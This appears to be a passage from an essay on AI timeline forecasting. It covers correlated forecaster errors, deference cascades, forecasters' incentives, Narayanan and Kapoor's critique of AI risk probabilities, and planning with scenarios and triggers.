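| 2,778 | 2,778 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

If forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, a group of any size provides no more evidence than 1/ρ independent forecasters would. Even at a correlation of 0.1, going from 100 respondents to 2,778 adds the equivalent of less than one independent forecaster.

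The spread of answers doesn't reveal this problem, because an error that everyone shares moves all the answers together. Suppose each forecaster's date has a standard error of 20 years and the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The standard deviation among the dates will be only about 14 years. A statistician who assumes that the 100 forecasters are independent will divide 14 by √100 and report a standard error of 1.4 years for the average, when the correct figure is about 14 years. For the same reason, the narrowing range of estimates that Sarma and colleagues describe could mean either that forecasters know more or that they copy each other more.

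Adding forecasters of a different kind strengthens the evidence more than adding more of the same kind. The first 100 AI researchers are worth 1.98 independent forecasters, and adding another 100 would raise that only to 1.99. Adding 100 economists instead would raise it to 3.3, if their errors had a correlation of 0.5 with each other but only 0.1 with the researchers' errors. This supports Sarma and colleagues' proposal to bring economists, cognitive scientists and historians of technology into AI forecasting.

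Nobody seems to have measured ρ, the correlation between forecasters' errors, for AI timelines. The arrival of AGI would give each forecaster only one error, which is too few to estimate a correlation. Researchers could estimate ρ from shorter-term questions about AI, but it might be different for questions about 2050. The few results so far suggest that ρ is well above zero, since both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress on all four resolved benchmark questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT).

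### Deference

One reason forecasts are correlated is that forecasters defer to people who have studied the question more. Suppose Ann has studied AI timelines and says 2035. Ben and Cal would each say 2055 on their own, but they respect Ann, so they move halfway towards her date and say 2045. A newcomer who averages the three dates gets about 2042, instead of the 2048 she would get if Ben and Cal had not deferred. The newcomer thinks she has given Ann's opinion a third of the weight, but it has two-thirds. If Ann then hears that two other people also expect AGI by the mid-2040s, she may become more confident, even though they chose that date partly because of her.

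If Ann knows more than Ben and Cal, moving towards her probably makes each of their forecasts better, so they haven't necessarily done anything wrong. The mistake is to count the three forecasts as separate opinions.

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a forum post from October 2022, suggests that much of what people know about timelines may come from the same ten or so people. It asks anyone without time to form a view to name the people they rely on, instead of just saying "median 2040". An accompanying survey drew 91 answers. Respondents most often said they relied on their own judgement or on Ajeya Cotra, and they named a wider range of people than the organisers had expected. But people with views of their own may have been more likely to answer, and some of the people named may themselves defer to others.

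Some forecasters try to limit how much other people's views influence the estimates they give. In a footnote on the forum page *Broad timelines*, one writes that he usually gives probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring, to avoid "deference cascades". Deferring would widen his range and make his median later, though it would also raise his probability for very early dates. He says he finds it hard to separate his own view from the one he would hold if he deferred, because he formed his own by talking to many people.

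Anyone who defers to a published survey also risks relying on an outdated result. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, published in February 2025, gives AI Impacts' date as 2061. That was the 2016 result, and the 2023 survey had already given an earlier date of 2047.

### Who forecasts, and what they stand to gain

Errors can also be correlated because the same kinds of people choose to forecast AI, or because they gain from the same answer. 80,000 Hours describes company leaders, an obvious example, as selected for optimism about AI and eager to promote their work and raise money. But it also thinks they have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of what these leaders say is knowledge and how much is salesmanship, because the companies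 keep much of the evidence secret.

Investors, unlike people who only talk about AI, lose money if they are wrong. Four large technology companies planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and Sarma and colleagues treat such spending as an implicit forecast. They also see this as circular, because the companies that spend the most often make the boldest predictions. A company may also spend out of fear that a rival will get there first. If being first would be worth $2 trillion and trying costs $100 billion, trying makes sense at any chance of success above 5%, so a company may spend heavily despite considerable doubt.

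Researchers and safety advocates have milder versions of the same problem. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that their colleagues keep reinforcing this belief. They also think that giving a high estimate of the risk of catastrophe has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment.

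An early date also makes a campaign sound more urgent, although some campaigners say they don't need one. In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of PauseAI US, which wants an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI, argues that most changes in timelines make no difference to a strong proposal. The leader adds that a good forecast can help with outreach, citing *AI 2027* as an example. People who publish a forecast partly to persuade others have a reason to prefer a striking date.

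Sceptics have reputations at stake too. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, and he has proposed a different architecture. If language models succeed, he will have been wrong in public, and his alternative will matter less. But he presumably developed the alternative because he already thought language models would fail, so his stake may result from his opinion. His dates are also not especially late. In October 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

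People who know a lot about AI nearly always have a stake in it, because most learned about it by working on it, investing in it or worrying about it. Ignoring them would leave mostly people who know little. A group's background also doesn't reliably predict its answer. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the forecasting community attracts people who worry about AI risk, yet superforecasters in the XPT put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts. Two approaches are more useful than dismissing a group. One is to give extra weight to a forecast that goes against the forecaster's interest, as when Kokotajlo moved his date later soon after publishing *AI 2027*. The other is to combine forecasts from groups with opposite biases, which can correct each other in a way that adding more members of either group could not.

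### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI, however many people agree on them. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

One way to estimate a probability is to count how often something happened in similar past cases. Insurers do this with car accidents, and their estimates might vary by only about 20% depending on which drivers they compare. To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, people have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

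Forecasters can also calculate a probability from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroid impacts, because they have observed thousands of small ones and can work out how much rarer large ones are. AI has no comparable theory. Some people have tried to predict how much computation AGI will need from estimates of how much the brain uses, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these predictions far weaker than those behind the asteroid calculations.

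That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the XPT, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while three-quarters of superforecasters put it at 1% or less. A good record is little reason to trust a forecaster on very unlikely events, because errors about them barely affect the score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, and the other never reports less than 1%. Telling them apart reliably with Brier scores would take about a trillion forecasts. Averaging many forecasts wouldn't help either if most of the forecasters share the same biases.

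The part about theory applies almost unchanged to timelines, since the brain-based models it criticises are timeline models. The part about past cases applies less strongly. Forecasters disagree about which base rate to use for AGI, but they can also extrapolate past AI progress, even if they don't know what level would amount to AGI.

The argument about scoring mostly doesn't apply to AI timelines, because the disputed probabilities are rarely tiny. If a forecaster keeps giving a 40% chance to events that happen 20% of the time, her Brier score will be worse than an accurate forecaster's by an average of 0.04 per question. Over about 64 independent questions, that difference would be twice its typical chance variation. Organisers can ask that many questions about the next few years of AI, though not about AGI itself.

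Narayanan and Kapoor accept that success in predicting AI milestones is evidence that a forecaster will predict later ones well. They object to milestone forecasts because the milestones are defined either vaguely or too narrowly to matter. In 2024 Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with this estimate because the question only required AI to do well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought policymakers could learn very little from the forecast.

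They are harsher about surveys of researchers, and think policymakers should ignore any that report only averages. They object partly that many researchers don't reply, a criticism AI Impacts has since answered at length. The lack of published reasons is a stronger objection, and it applies to the survey's estimated arrival dates as much as to its risk figures.

### Deciding without an agreed probability

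Governments have to act without knowing when AGI will arrive, and whatever they do implies something about the probability. A programme that costs $1 billion and would save $10 billion if AGI arrived by 2039 is worth paying for if the chance of that is above 10%. LEAP's answers imply a chance of about 20%, and Metaculus gives more than 50%, so the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the programme cost $3 billion, the threshold would be 30%, and the two forecasts would lead to different decisions. A doctoral researcher commenting on Marcus's blog recommends starting with such thresholds when estimating AI risk, because people care about the probabilities only in relation to particular decisions.

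Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help under a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. In a comment on their essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil (since renamed), Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor also place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a principle about government, and a person can accept it without thinking the risk is low.

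This argument is also weaker for most decisions that depend on timelines. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts need less justification when the policies based on them are less drastic, and funding a team to test AI systems, for example, restricts nobody.

80,000 Hours compares the disagreement among experts to boarding an aeroplane. If 30% of experts say that the plane will explode and 70% say that it won't, a passenger shouldn't act as if there were no danger. The comparison is more persuasive if the 30% inspected the plane themselves than if they are all repeating one mechanic's report. In the second case the passenger has only one warning, though she should still want to talk to the mechanic before boarding.

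Shorter-term questions are one way to find out whose warnings to trust, but in Epoch AI's comparison they didn't distinguish people who expect advanced AI early from people who expect it late.

### Scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, instead of planning around the most likely date. Agencies could plan for AGI arriving soon, arriving late or having little economic effect for years, just as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Some preparations, such as hiring technical staff and learning to test AI systems, would be useful in almost any case, while others, such as strict safety rules that take effect soon, make sense only if AGI is near.

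The report also recommends deciding in advance what evidence should prompt a new assessment. Proposed triggers include AI completing several-week software projects without help and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise the assumptions behind their later scenarios. Security measures would depend on what AI can do in tests, and help for workers would depend on lost jobs or falling wages.

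Under this approach, less depends on a single date, but agencies still need probabilities. No agency can prepare for everything, and deciding that a scenario is plausible enough to fund means roughly judging how probable it is. People also disagree about which policies are good in every scenario. The leader of PauseAI US thinks the case for an indefinite pause holds up even if timelines change, while Narayanan and Kapoor consider restrictions on AI development harmful.

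Triggers also have practical problems. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating them as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and reached other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but policy did not change dramatically after any one of them. People argue about what a milestone means once AI reaches it. Companies also own the data on how much AI research is automated, so a government might not learn that AI had passed the halfway mark until long afterwards.

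A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Suppose a government needs three years to set up a programme for workers displaced by AI, and its trigger occurs one year before large-scale displacement begins. The programme will be two years late. To choose an earlier trigger, the government has to estimate how long AI will take to get from that trigger to large-scale displacement, which is another timeline forecast.
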